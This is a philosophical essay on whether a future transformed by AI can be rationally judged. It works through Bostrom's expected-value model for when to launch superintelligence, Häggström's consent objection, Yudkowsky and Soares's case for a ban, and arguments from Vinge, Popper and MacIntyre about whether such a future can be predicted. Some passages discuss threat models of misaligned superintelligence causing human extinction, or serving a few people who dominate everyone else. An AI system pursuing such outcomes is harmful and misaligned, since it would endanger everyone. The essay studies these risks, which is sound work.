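# Whether a future transformed by AI can be rationally judged good or bad

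## What it takes to judge a future transformed by AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on society are at least as large as those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Philosophers, AI developers and voters disagree about whether its effects would be good or bad, and about whether anyone can rationally judge them in advance.

Some people welcome a future transformed by AI. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and create "a world of abundance and empowerment". Others oppose it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares the companies' race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and argues that the driver has to stop,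 not just slow to 50. Still others refuse to judge, often using the writer Vernor Vinge's familiar argument that nobody can foresee what will follow the arrival of minds greater than human ones. This seemingly modest position needs a defence as much as hope or opposition does, because it rests on claims about what people can know or which questions make sense.

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets the bar higher, at a system more capable than large organisations of people. AI counts as transformative because of its effects on society, whatever its abilities, so a society could get transformative AI without superintelligence, or the reverse. The report calculates that if the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls fourfold every year, a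 job that costs $1 billion today will cost just under $1,000 in ten years. AI no more capable than today's might then transform an economy simply by being cheap. The report also allows that AI could reach human-level general ability and still change society no more than the internet or the smartphone did, in which case it would not count as transformative.

By the autumn of 2026 the prospect is no longer remote. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A day later the community around Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). AI also does a growing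 share of the work of building AI. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research staff now use 3.1 working days of AI agents' effort for each working day of their own. OpenAI has what it calls an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It concedes that it does not yet know how to complete this self-improvement safely. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that the company's chief scientist wants AI companies to slow down voluntarily and wants mandatory safety rules.

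### Outcomes, policies and attitudes

Much of the disagreement about this future arises because some people are judging outcomes, others policies, and others attitudes. An outcome is a state of the world, such as a society in which machines do all the paid work. A policy is something a person, company or government can do, and it is good or bad only compared with an alternative, such as training a model now rather than in six months. An attitude is a response, such as hope or dread, that can fit the evidence well or badly but doesn't commit anyone to a course of action.

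Judging the outcome of AI development is different from judging a policy for getting there. Amodei hopes for the outcome more openly than almost anyone, but he also wants the industry to slow down. He doesn't want it to stop, however. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a passage in which he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Häggström's fog analogy is also about policy, since a driver can agree that the town across the canyon is lovely and still brake.

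Opinion polls mix attitudes towards AI, views on policy and judgments of the future, and their results look less contradictory once a reader separates them. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of respondents expressed concern about a potential threat to human survival, which is an attitude. Respondents to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which is a view on policy. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports another view on policy, that over half of US voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. A person can consistently want ordinary AI to arrive slowly and superintelligence never to arrive. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of Americans say AI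 is developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. These respondents are judging the speed of development, and we can't tell from their answers whether they think the resulting future would be good or bad.

A verdict here is an all-things-considered judgement that a change should be welcomed or opposed, compared with a stated alternative. The alternative is easy to forget when judging an outcome. It could be the society of 2026, or the society that would exist at the later date without the AI, among others. The verdict also depends on the date chosen. Genewein and colleagues think AI may bring a series of transformations rather than one great step, in which case there would be no single "after" to approve or condemn.

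### Four inputs

A person needs at least four things to reach even a simple-looking verdict, such as that a society in which machines do all the paid work would be worse than the present one.

Judging a future in which machines do all the paid work requires, among other things, predicting who will own the machines, whether people without wages will have an income, and whether governments that no longer depend on taxing workers will still listen to them. The scenario alone doesn't answer these questions.

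Judging a future also requires a standard of value. If work matters only for the pay and the product, losing it matters little once everyone has an income, but if being needed by other people is part of a good life, the loss could be serious. Two people who make the same predictions can therefore disagree about whether that future is good, and more forecasting won't settle their disagreement.

Judging such a future also requires some understanding of what it would be like to live in it, beyond a list of facts about those lives. A retired miner can tell a younger one a good deal about life without work, but nobody can yet describe what it is like to live for three hundred years or with a much larger memory.

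Finally, judging a future transformed by AI requires a way to weigh its effects against each other. The same change may cure one person and leave another with nothing to do all day. The effects also vary in likelihood, and many have not occurred to anyone. Whoever judges the future has to combine these effects into a single judgement or explain why they can't be combined.

Verdicts differ in how much they depend on each of these inputs. "It would be bad if the machines killed everyone" requires almost nothing beyond a prediction, because that outcome is bad by nearly every standard of value and there are no unfamiliar lives to imagine. Even with a perfect prediction, the verdict "It would be bad if everyone were rich, safe and idle" would depend on the standard and on what those lives would be like for the people living them.

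### What "resolved rationally" can mean

People who ask whether reason can resolve the matter may have any of three kinds of resolution in mind. In the strictest, reason compels one verdict, so everyone who has the evidence and makes no mistake reaches it. A looser kind allows several reasonable verdicts. For example, two doctors may study the same scans and disagree about whether to operate or wait, though neither has made a mistake. Philosophers call the view that this can happen permissivism. In the third kind, no verdict is justified and the rational course is to hold none. This still resolves the matter, just as showing that a fair coin's next toss is unpredictable settles whether to be confident of heads.

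Which of these is correct matters in practice. Häggström and Amodei follow the same events, and Häggström quotes Amodei's proposals before rejecting them. If reason compels one verdict, at least one of them has reasoned badly or lacks evidence the other has. Under permissivism, both might be reasonable, and each could keep trying to persuade the other without accusing him of an error. If no verdict is justified, both have overreached. The answer need not be the same for every target. Reason might require opposition to one reckless experiment but justify no view on the society of the year 2200.

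### Having no verdict

A person can lack a verdict in several quite different ways.

A traveller who has not looked at the timetable does not know whether the last train leaves at ten or at eleven. This is ignorance, because an answer exists and the traveller can look it up. A shopper who compares two identical tins of tomatoes at the same price and finds them equally good is indifferent between them, and a penny off either tin would decide the matter.

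Two options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose a woman can become a village doctor or join an orchestra, and after long thought she finds neither life better. She still finds neither better when the doctor's pay is raised by a hundred pounds a year. If the two lives had been exactly equal, the raise would have made the doctor's life better. This suggests that the lives are incomparable but does not prove it, because a woman who simply did not know which life was better might not be swayed by the raise either.

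Suspending judgement means considering a question and deliberately taking neither side. An aunt who has heard both children's accounts of a broken window, and for now believes neither child, has suspended judgement, unlike a neighbour who never heard about the window. Silence means declining to discuss the question at all. A father whose daughter asks which of his children he loves most stays silent because he thinks the question is improper. He may or may not have an answer. People also stay silent when they think a question has no clear meaning.

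These conditions call for different treatment. Better forecasts reduce ignorance about life after transformative AI, but they don't help someone who finds that life incomparable with the present one. Only an argument about the question itself might move someone who is silent. None of these conditions stops anyone from acting. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, points out that assumptions about humanity's future already shape private decisions and public policy, so a person who announces no verdict may still be acting on one.

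### A small case in numbers

Decision theorists standardly weigh uncertain outcomes by calculating an action's expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add the results. These probabilities can be credences, which are degrees of confidence in a claim, expressed as numbers from 0 to 1.

Suppose a government can permit a new technology or keep it banned. Set the value of the ban at 0. Permission either turns out well, which is worth 100, or badly, which is worth −300. An official whose credence in the good outcome is 0.8 calculates:

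0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−300) = 80 − 60 = +20

She votes to permit. Her colleague has a credence of 0.7 in the good outcome, calculates an expected value of 70 − 90 = −20, and votes to keep the ban. The break-even credence is 0.75, so a modest difference in confidence reverses the decision. A difference in values can also reverse it. If the bad outcome is worth −1,000, even a credence of 0.9 in the good one gives an expected value of 90 − 100 = −10.

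Perhaps neither official has grounds for a figure as exact as 0.8. Their uncertainty can instead be represented by imprecise credences, using a set of probability distributions that philosophers call a representor. If the set includes every credence in the good outcome from 0.6 to 0.9, the expected value of permission ranges from −60 to +60. On one widely discussed rule, an official should prefer an option only if it does better on every distribution in the set, and here neither option does. Sweetening permission by 5 points moves the range to −55 to +65, so neither option is better on every distribution even then. This is the same pattern as in the example of the doctor and the orchestra, except that here the values are definite and only the probabilities are vague.

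Under a more cautious rule, the official compares each option's worst expected value, which is −60 for permission and 0 for the ban, and chooses the ban. The evidence is the same under both rules, so whoever picks the rule is making part of the decision. Sometimes the choice is clear even when the probabilities are imprecise. If the set runs only from 0.8 to 0.9, permission has an expected value between +20 and +60 and is the better option under both rules.

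The sum includes only the two outcomes that someone thought to list. Some philosophers argue that the consequences nobody thought of matter enough to leave people clueless, with no justified view on which of two actions has the better consequences overall.

### Ethics in the dark

Bostrom had described many of these problems two years earlier in *Technological revolutions: Ethics and policy in the dark* (2007), a chapter in a book about nanotechnology. LessWrong's *Technological revolution* defines a technological revolution as a dramatic and fairly quick change in important social structures that follows the introduction of some new technology, such as agriculture, movable type, the atomic bomb or the internet. Bostrom names three difficulties for anyone who has to assess such a change while it is only beginning.

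The long-term impacts of AI are unpredictable. Bostrom suggests imagining people on the eve of an earlier revolution assessing its ethics with today's principles and methods. This exercise should probably make us modest about our own assessments. The first farmers, however careful, might have foreseen larger grain stores and harder work, but would hardly have foreseen writing, taxation or factories.

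Human agency complicates the judgment. Judging a policy presupposes someone who chooses it, but nobody chose the industrial revolution, which resulted from countless separate decisions by people with other aims. AI is a mixed case, since some decisions about it are visibly chosen. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, as Ortutay reported. Announcing the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the size of the risk depends on what builders and governments do, so people should ask how to build AI as well as whether to. This is right for anyone who can influence those decisions, but the dice may be a fair description for a citizen of a small country with no AI industry and no vote in California or Beijing.

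Technological revolutions also change culture and perhaps human nature. According to the LessWrong account, earlier revolutions changed how people relate to the natural world, whereas coming ones could directly change mortality, memory, mood and thought. This contrast is slightly overstated, because dairy farming also changed human genes over many generations by spreading the ability to digest milk in adulthood, though herders didn't intend this. Deliberate changes to human nature affect both the standard of value and the understanding of the lives being judged, because the people who result may want different things from the people doing the judging.

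Bostrom also asks whether people should narrow or widen the scope of their deliberations about such matters. He points to the convention against ad hominem arguments in science. Facts about who is making a claim, such as their funding or their record, often do bear on whether to believe it, but he suggests that scientists restrict such arguments because experience has shown how easily they turn a discussion into a feud. The same reasoning could support keeping some speculation about the far future out of policy debates, even where the speculation is relevant and the question it addresses is meaningful. Such a rule would also exclude sound arguments of the restricted kind.

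## A worked verdict on building superintelligence now or later

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people alive today. He has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, and he hasn't withdrawn that warning. But he argues that living people have so much to gain that even a large risk of extinction could be worth taking. Unlike most verdicts on superintelligence, his is worked out in equations, so readers can change an assumption and see how the answer changes.

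Some writers compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. A roulette player can put the gun down and be safe, but people alive today have no safe option, because about 170,000 die every day already.

### Now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes the average living person has 40 years left without it, roughly world life expectancy minus the median age. He also assumes that if the launch succeeds, new medicine will hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, so people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once.

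Let p be the probability of failure. Launching gives each person an expected (1 − p) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as p is below about 97 per cent. In general, if people expect L0 more years without superintelligence and L1 more after a successful launch, launching beats never launching when

p < 1 − L0/L1

In a comment under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom admits he picked 1,400 "somewhat arbitrarily". The exact figure matters little so long as it is large, since even 400 years would give a threshold of 90 per cent. But if success added only 20 years, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent.

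One reader objected that the formula scores a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone the same as certainly killing 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would agree to the second. Bostrom replied that the formula shows only when life expectancy rises, and that calling such a risk acceptable would be misleading.

### What a later year is worth

Bostrom also weights each year of life by its quality. He assumes that the weights are positive, however, and tries only later lives that are as good as present ones, twice as good or ten times as good. Lower weights matter far more. Let q be the value of a year after a successful launch, where a year of present life is worth 1. The condition becomes

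p < 1 − L0/(q × L1)

The thresholds for q below 1 in this table are illustrative and are not Bostrom's.

| Value of a later year (q) | 1,400 later years, in present years | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14,000 | 99.7% |
| 1 | 1,400 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 140 | 71% |
| 0.03 | 42 | 5% |
| below about 0.029 | under 40 | none |

Assuming that later life is ten times better than ours raises the threshold by less than three points, because it was already close to 100 per cent. If we assume later life is bad enough, launching isn't worthwhile even if it is perfectly safe. A person could choose a low q without expecting misery. Someone who thinks a good life means bringing up children, doing useful work and growing old among familiar people might see little value in centuries without any of that.

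### The price of a year's delay

The choice is usually between launching superintelligence now and launching it later. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. Suppose that 1 per cent of people die each year and that a launch today carries a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone. Launching today gives each person an 80 per cent chance of surviving to benefit. If the launch is delayed by a year, each person has a 99 per cent chance of living to see it, so it must succeed with a probability of 0.80/0.99, or about 0.808, to give them the same chance of benefiting. Ignoring the value of the extra year before launch, waiting is better if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

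Bostrom's timing model is similar, but uses a yearly mortality of 2.5 per cent, the constant rate that gives people 40 more years on average. At that rate, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least about 2 percentage points. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a 20 per cent risk falls by 2 points in the first year, so waiting is barely worthwhile. In the model, the best time to launch is after eight months.

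That mortality rate is too high for judging a short delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. Most people now alive will die decades from now, and a constant rate counts many of those deaths too early. Replacing 2.5 per cent with 1 per cent in Bostrom's formula lengthens the recommended wait from eight months to about eight and a half years.

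Bostrom goes on to add three refinements. He discounts the future by 3 per cent a year, so that later years count for less. He then makes life after the launch twice as good as life now. Finally he allows for risk aversion, since few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot. The recommended waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shift as he adds each refinement to the ones before it:

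| Risk today, and share of it removed each year | Basic model | Discounting added | Better life added | Risk aversion added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 10% a year | 8 months | 2.6 years | none | 1.1 years |
| 50%, 1% a year | none | 29.1 years | none | 4.4 years |
| 50%, 10% a year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 95%, 10% a year | 15.5 years | 17.4 years | 12.8 years | 14.1 years |

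In the second row, the advice goes from launching at once to waiting 29 years, then back to launching at once, then to waiting four years, even though nothing we know about AI has changed. The other rows are steadier, and Bostrom is right that delays of more than a couple of decades occur only in fairly extreme cases, at least while q is 1 or more. A low q also lengthens the wait. For a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, with no discounting, his equations give a wait of about three and a half years at q = 0.1 and 29 years at q = 0.03.

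In his most elaborate models, Bostrom drops the assumption that safety research progresses steadily. He expects it to speed up once developers have the finished system, because they can then test it and use it to help with the research. In that case the best plan is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it widely.

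No single launch date suits everyone alive today. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so on these assumptions they should want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could backfire, for example by driving the work underground or becoming a permanent ban. He concludes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. That caution is easily lost in summaries, as when Clark (2026) covered the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, under a heading that ended "so we should go for it".

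### Counting later generations

The 97 per cent figure depends heavily on leaving out people who are not yet born. Suppose we include them and assume, for illustration, that humanity would be equally numerous and last equally long with or without superintelligence. Longer lives then add no life-years overall, because the same number is divided among fewer people. Only the quality of those years matters, and launching beats never launching when p is below 1 − 1/q. That threshold is 50 per cent if later years are twice as good as they would otherwise have been, and 9 per cent if they are a tenth better.

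Humanity might not last equally long in both cases. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that a superintelligence could protect people from other dangers, such as engineered diseases. Delay lowers the risk from AI but prolongs exposure to these other dangers, so the better choice depends on which risk is larger. On this view, the harm of waiting a year is the chance that something else causes extinction in that year, and individual deaths hardly matter. If that chance were 0.1 per cent and the AI risk were 20 per cent, waiting a year would be worthwhile even if it cut the AI risk by only 0.08 percentage points, a tenth of the earlier figure.

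This still doesn't justify waiting for perfect safety. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. People who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

Even a modest concern for later generations makes the best launch date much later. One reader reran Bostrom's basic model on the assumption that living people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make the future safer. With a risk that starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best launch date moved from eight months away to 11 years away, and people could still expect to live for about another thousand years.

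Another commenter, Oliver Habryka, argued that the same reasoning would have led any earlier generation to risk humanity for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he doesn't endorse counting only the living as a complete view, but thinks its implications are worth working out because it may be part of a more plausible view. That is reasonable, but it means the paper's result considers only some of the people affected.

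### If the later lives are bad

Everything so far assumes that the later lives are worth living. If they would be bad on balance, q is negative and launching is worse than never launching, however safe it is.

Suppose later lives would be bad either way, so that the future is worth −10 without superintelligence and −100 with it, while extinction is worth 0. Launching then has the higher expected value only if the risk of extinction is above 90 per cent. This is the same calculation that produced the 97 per cent threshold, with different values, though most people will see the new result as a reason to reject it. Whether the calculation ranks extinction as the worst outcome or the best depends entirely on how good or bad the later lives would be.

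A launch could also leave people alive in conditions worse than death. Several readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that its model omits this possibility, and one feared an AI that faithfully serves a few powerful people and lets them dominate everyone else forever. Such outcomes can matter even if they are unlikely. If a launch carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction and a 7 per cent risk of 1,400 years that are each ten times as bad as a present year is good, the expected gain over never launching almost disappears.

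One reason for optimism is that many people try to make lives go well, while hardly anyone wants misery for its own sake. Most suffering is a by-product of other aims. This is decent evidence about people with minds like ours, but weaker evidence about people who have redesigned their own motives.

### Consent

A patient who agrees to dangerous surgery risks only their own life, but whoever launches superintelligence risks everyone's. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should jump an opening bridge. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. Sane passengers would refuse. An expected-value calculation also favours refusing, because a 1 per cent risk of death takes almost five months off the expected life of someone with 40 years left. We therefore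 can't tell from this example whether consent matters in its own right. But if the jump would add years to the passengers' lives on average, many of them would still be furious with a driver who didn't ask.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence, though he concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban. This requirement doesn't change any number in the formula, but it means a launch could pass the 97 per cent test easily and still be wrong.

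Jan Kulveit, commenting on the paper, made the related complaint that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's preferences. Bostrom replied that an analysis of the options can inform a decision no matter who makes it, as a surgeon's figures can inform a patient's choice. This is fair, but the figures help only if they measure something the patient cares about, and many people want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as for the world to continue after they die.

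If the decision requires majority consent and healthy people vote to wait, dying people who would gladly take the risk lose their only chance, and they have not agreed to that either. People who are not yet born can't vote at all.

### The case for stopping

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach the opposite verdict in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and want an international ban on research towards superintelligence. According to the summary of their case that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), developers can't reliably predict or control modern AI because they adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, without designing how it works inside. Soares considers alignment, the task of giving an AI the goals its makers intend, nearly impossible at present. He also argues that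 engineers, who usually learn from machines that fail, would get no second attempt at superintelligence because the first failure would kill everyone.

The argument has many critics, including the AI company Mechanize, which has an obvious interest in the matter. Mechanize disputes the book in an essay reposted as *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, but calls it the closest thing to a canonical case for doom. The point about second attempts seems stronger to me than the claim of near-certain doom, because it holds at any level of risk.

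In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the argument that superintelligence should be built now for the sake of people who are dying. They call "now or never" a false dichotomy. Ordinary medical research can continue without superintelligence, narrow AI can speed it up, and doctors could preserve the brains of people who die in the meantime until medicine can revive them. They think these routes give even the sick and dying better odds than a rogue superintelligence would. They add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in such danger for the chance of a cure.

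### Where the two sides part

Bostrom disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares most about how high the risk is. If he put it at 99 per cent, the best choice under his basic model would be never to launch if safety research made no progress, and to wait about 16 years if it removed a tenth of the risk each year. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept his way of counting and still call for a halt. The two sides also disagree about how fast safety can improve. Bostrom expects rapid progress once a finished system exists, but a developer who gets no second attempt may not survive long enough to study it.

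They also differ over the alternatives, though less than their slogans suggest. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments would justify a longer wait. In one of his scenarios, with a finished system available and a 50 per cent risk, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. It grows to 6.3 years if other medicine has already cut mortality to the level he expects from superintelligence, and to about 15 years if he also halves the discount rate. But he thinks longevity research has been slow and few people will choose brain preservation.

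Some of the disagreement is moral. Under Bostrom's basic model, launching at once is the best choice if the risk is 95 per cent and there is no prospect of making AI safer. Yudkowsky and Soares call it "mustache-twirling villainy" to risk every life on the planet for a small chance of one's own immortality. Their objection is partly about whose interests count and partly about whether the people put at risk have agreed to it.

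The two sides hardly disagree about the value of a good outcome. Bostrom expects a successful launch to bring lives far better than ours, and Yudkowsky and Soares would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. Both take a high q for granted. A reader who doesn't share that assumption could accept either side's estimate of the risk and still reject the future both hope for.

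### Finding a value for q

The formula requires a value for q but provides no way to find one. Evidence can at least help us estimate the risk of failure and the pace of safety research, and a policy that doesn't depend on the destination might not require q.

Researchers can assess familiar lives by asking the people living them. Bostrom cites a 1998 study in which Tsevat and colleagues asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up in return for excellent health. More than two thirds would give up a month at most. The people who made decisions on their behalf systematically underestimated how much the patients wanted to keep their time. Researchers have nobody to ask about the life that q is supposed to measure, and whether an outsider can judge it is a separate problem.

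## Whether life after superhuman AI is unpredictable in principle

Nobody can put a value on a life they know nothing about, so every estimate of q depends on a prediction of what life after superintelligence will be like. Some writers argue that life after superhuman AI is unpredictable in principle, so the better evidence and methods that can improve ordinary predictions would not help. If they are right, there are no grounds for expecting lives far better than ours, as Bostrom does, or for expecting worse ones.

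### Foreseeing what greater minds will do

Early in his career, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story similar to one he had in mind about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge law* reproduces Vinge's account of this. Vinge concluded that once there are minds greater than ours, history will have reached "a place where extrapolation breaks down". He wrote that Mark Twain could have predicted television but a dog never could.

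In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if that happened before 2005 or after 2030. He compared this change to the rise of humans, who can test an idea in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can test a trait by letting animals live or die with it. He argued that machines able to run such tests even faster would leave us as far behind as we left the other animals. Vinge called this event the Singularity, and wrote that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

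The 1993 essay doesn't explain why the wall should be opaque. Yudkowsky (2007) credits Vinge with a premise that would explain it, namely that only a mind at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind could predict what the superhuman mind would do. With that premise added, the argument runs as follows.

1. After a certain point, minds more capable than any human will make the decisions that shape society.
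2. Nobody can know what a mind will do without being at least as capable as that mind.
3. No human is as capable as those minds will be.
4. So no human can know what society will be like after that point.

Yudkowsky supports the claim about capability with the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play those moves and be as good at chess as Deep Blue. The *event horizon thesis* makes the same point about superintelligence: a person who could always predict its actions would already be superintelligent.

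This is a good argument about moves. The conclusion, however, is about what society will be like, which depends on where the moves lead.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr G. A weak player watching the game can't tell their styles apart. He can only predict that each man will make the best move he himself can find, so in any given position he would predict the same move from both. He can still be confident that Kasparov will win.

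The winner of a chess game can be much easier to predict than the moves. Suppose, for illustration, that the spectator has a one-in-three chance of guessing each of Kasparov's moves. His chance of guessing all of Kasparov's moves in a 40-move game is about one in 12 billion billion, but he might reasonably be 95 per cent sure who will win.

The same thing happens when a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict a single turn, but you can expect to arrive as long as you know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, drives competently and knows the way. *Vingean uncertainty* adds that as a player gets stronger, we can become less sure of their moves but more sure of the result.

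So the argument works only if the premise about capability is true of outcomes, but it is true only of exact actions. Predicting a superintelligence would still be harder than predicting Kasparov. A spectator knows Kasparov's aim from the rules of chess, but no such rules specify the aims of a superintelligence. Someone who knew its abilities but not its aims would be like a spectator who knows that Kasparov is playing but not which color he has, and who can therefore predict that Kasparov will win but not whether White or Black will.

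A chess spectator also knows from the rules which moves are possible. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes domains where we don't know all the rules and might not recognise a solution even if we saw one, like an eleventh-century reader looking at the blueprint of an air conditioner. That reader could still predict that engineers who wanted a cool room would get one, provided he trusted their ability. But he would be wrong to say that nobody could ever cool a room in August. Not knowing the rules therefore weakens claims about what a superintelligence could never do more than it weakens claims about what one will achieve.

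Kasparov also has only one opponent, who is weaker than he is. When two players are equally strong, knowing their strength doesn't help predict the winner. Similarly, if several superintelligences in a society pursued conflicting aims, it might be impossible to predict that society's future from the aims of any one of them.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Vinge's argument is about the limits of human minds, but Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, made one that would apply even if nobody ever built a greater mind. He argued against historicism, by which he meant the view that history follows laws that let us predict its later stages, as many Marxists believed. In the preface he added to *The Poverty of Historicism* in 1957, he claimed to have refuted it "for strictly logical reasons" (quoted by naimisha_forest in *Can we predict the future course of history?*). He reasoned that the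 growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that rational or scientific methods can't predict how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict history's future course.

Popper's argument depends mainly on the claim that future knowledge is unpredictable. He defends it by pointing out that we can't know today what we will first learn tomorrow, because then we would already know it. More formally, he holds that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. It can get them only by doing the work, and by then it is too late to predict them. He extends this to societies of predictors. If Popper is right, an AI couldn't foresee its own discoveries, though it might foresee ones that people are going to make.

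Popper says his argument doesn't rule out every social prediction, since economists can still test a theory by predicting what will happen under certain conditions. It rules out predicting history only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence history. An article in Mises Wire mentions the defense that Marx described tendencies rather than inevitable stages. If so, the argument doesn't apply to him. Anyone who makes a conditional forecast about AI, or describes a tendency, can also reply that the argument doesn't apply to them.

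This limit matters because new knowledge can strongly influence history without determining all of it. A physicist in 1900 could not have predicted nuclear weapons, but could safely have predicted that people in 2000 would still eat, argue with their relatives and die before the age of 150. Superhuman AI would make even these predictions less safe. If research becomes much faster and finds ways to alter the human body and brain, new knowledge could change how long people live and what they need. Popper's argument would then apply to more of the future than it did in 1957.

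Alasdair MacIntyre develops the same thought in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981). Suppose someone in the Stone Age predicts that people will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, and so invents the wheel. It is then too late to predict its invention. MacIntyre concludes that the idea of predicting a radically new concept is incoherent. Historians may still be able to explain afterwards how people came to think of it.

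The forecaster could have avoided the problem with a vaguer prediction. "Someone will find an easier way to move heavy loads" requires no concept of a wheel, and it would have been true and useful. MacIntyre's argument also doesn't apply to inventions that people have already described. Writers described thinking machines, copies of human minds and thousand-year lives long before anyone could achieve them. These are the features that make the future sound strange, and because we can name them, we can ask what would follow from them.

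The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude illustrates the difference between predicting the content of a discovery and predicting its effects. Predicting the whole proof would have meant finding it. But mathematicians already knew what a proof would have to establish and had worked out many theorems that would follow if the hypothesis was true. Anyone who had watched AI improve at mathematics could also have expected it to solve famous problems at a growing rate, without knowing how.

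This is a favourable case, because people had asked the question long before anyone found the answer. In 1800, by contrast, nobody was asking what society would do with radio waves, because nobody had thought of them. Someone could have predicted then that physicists would keep making discoveries, but not that one of them would let people listen to broadcast music at home.

### MacIntyre's other sources of unpredictability

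New concepts are one of four sources of unpredictability that MacIntyre finds in human affairs. Another is that people can't predict their own decisions. A woman undecided between two jobs can't predict which she will take, or anything that depends on her choice, although her sister may be able to. The directors of an AI company have the same problem when they try to predict what their industry will do next, because that depends partly on their own decisions.

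MacIntyre also compares social life to a game in which every player tries to guess what the others will do, knows that they are guessing too, and has reasons to mislead them. Real life is more complicated than the games theorists study, since people play several at once and may disagree about which one they are playing. Finally, chance makes events hard to predict, as when William III of England died after his horse stumbled on a molehill.

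None of these four obstacles depends on superhuman minds. They also prevented people in 1750 from predicting the world of 1850, so they are no reason to think AI will create a new barrier to prediction. AI might even weaken one of them. If a single system came to control everything, it would have no rivals to outguess, and the future under it might be easier to predict than the future of a continent of competing states, though it could still be terrible.

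MacIntyre also explains why people can usually predict one another quite well. They coordinate their activities, so a traveller knows when the train will leave and a student knows when the lecture will start. They know statistical regularities even when they don't know the causes, for example that more people catch colds in winter. They also know many laws of nature and some causes in society, such as the effect of parents' social class on how long children stay at school.

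The laws of nature will hold after any change in society. Agents that want to cooperate will also have to make themselves predictable to one another, though perhaps in ways that people can't follow. Statistical and social regularities are less likely to hold, and forecasters have a mixed record with them even in familiar societies. We know these regularities from observing people who grow up in families, need jobs and die within about a century. If many of those living after the change do none of these things, the old regularities won't apply to them.

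### The exchange of 1998

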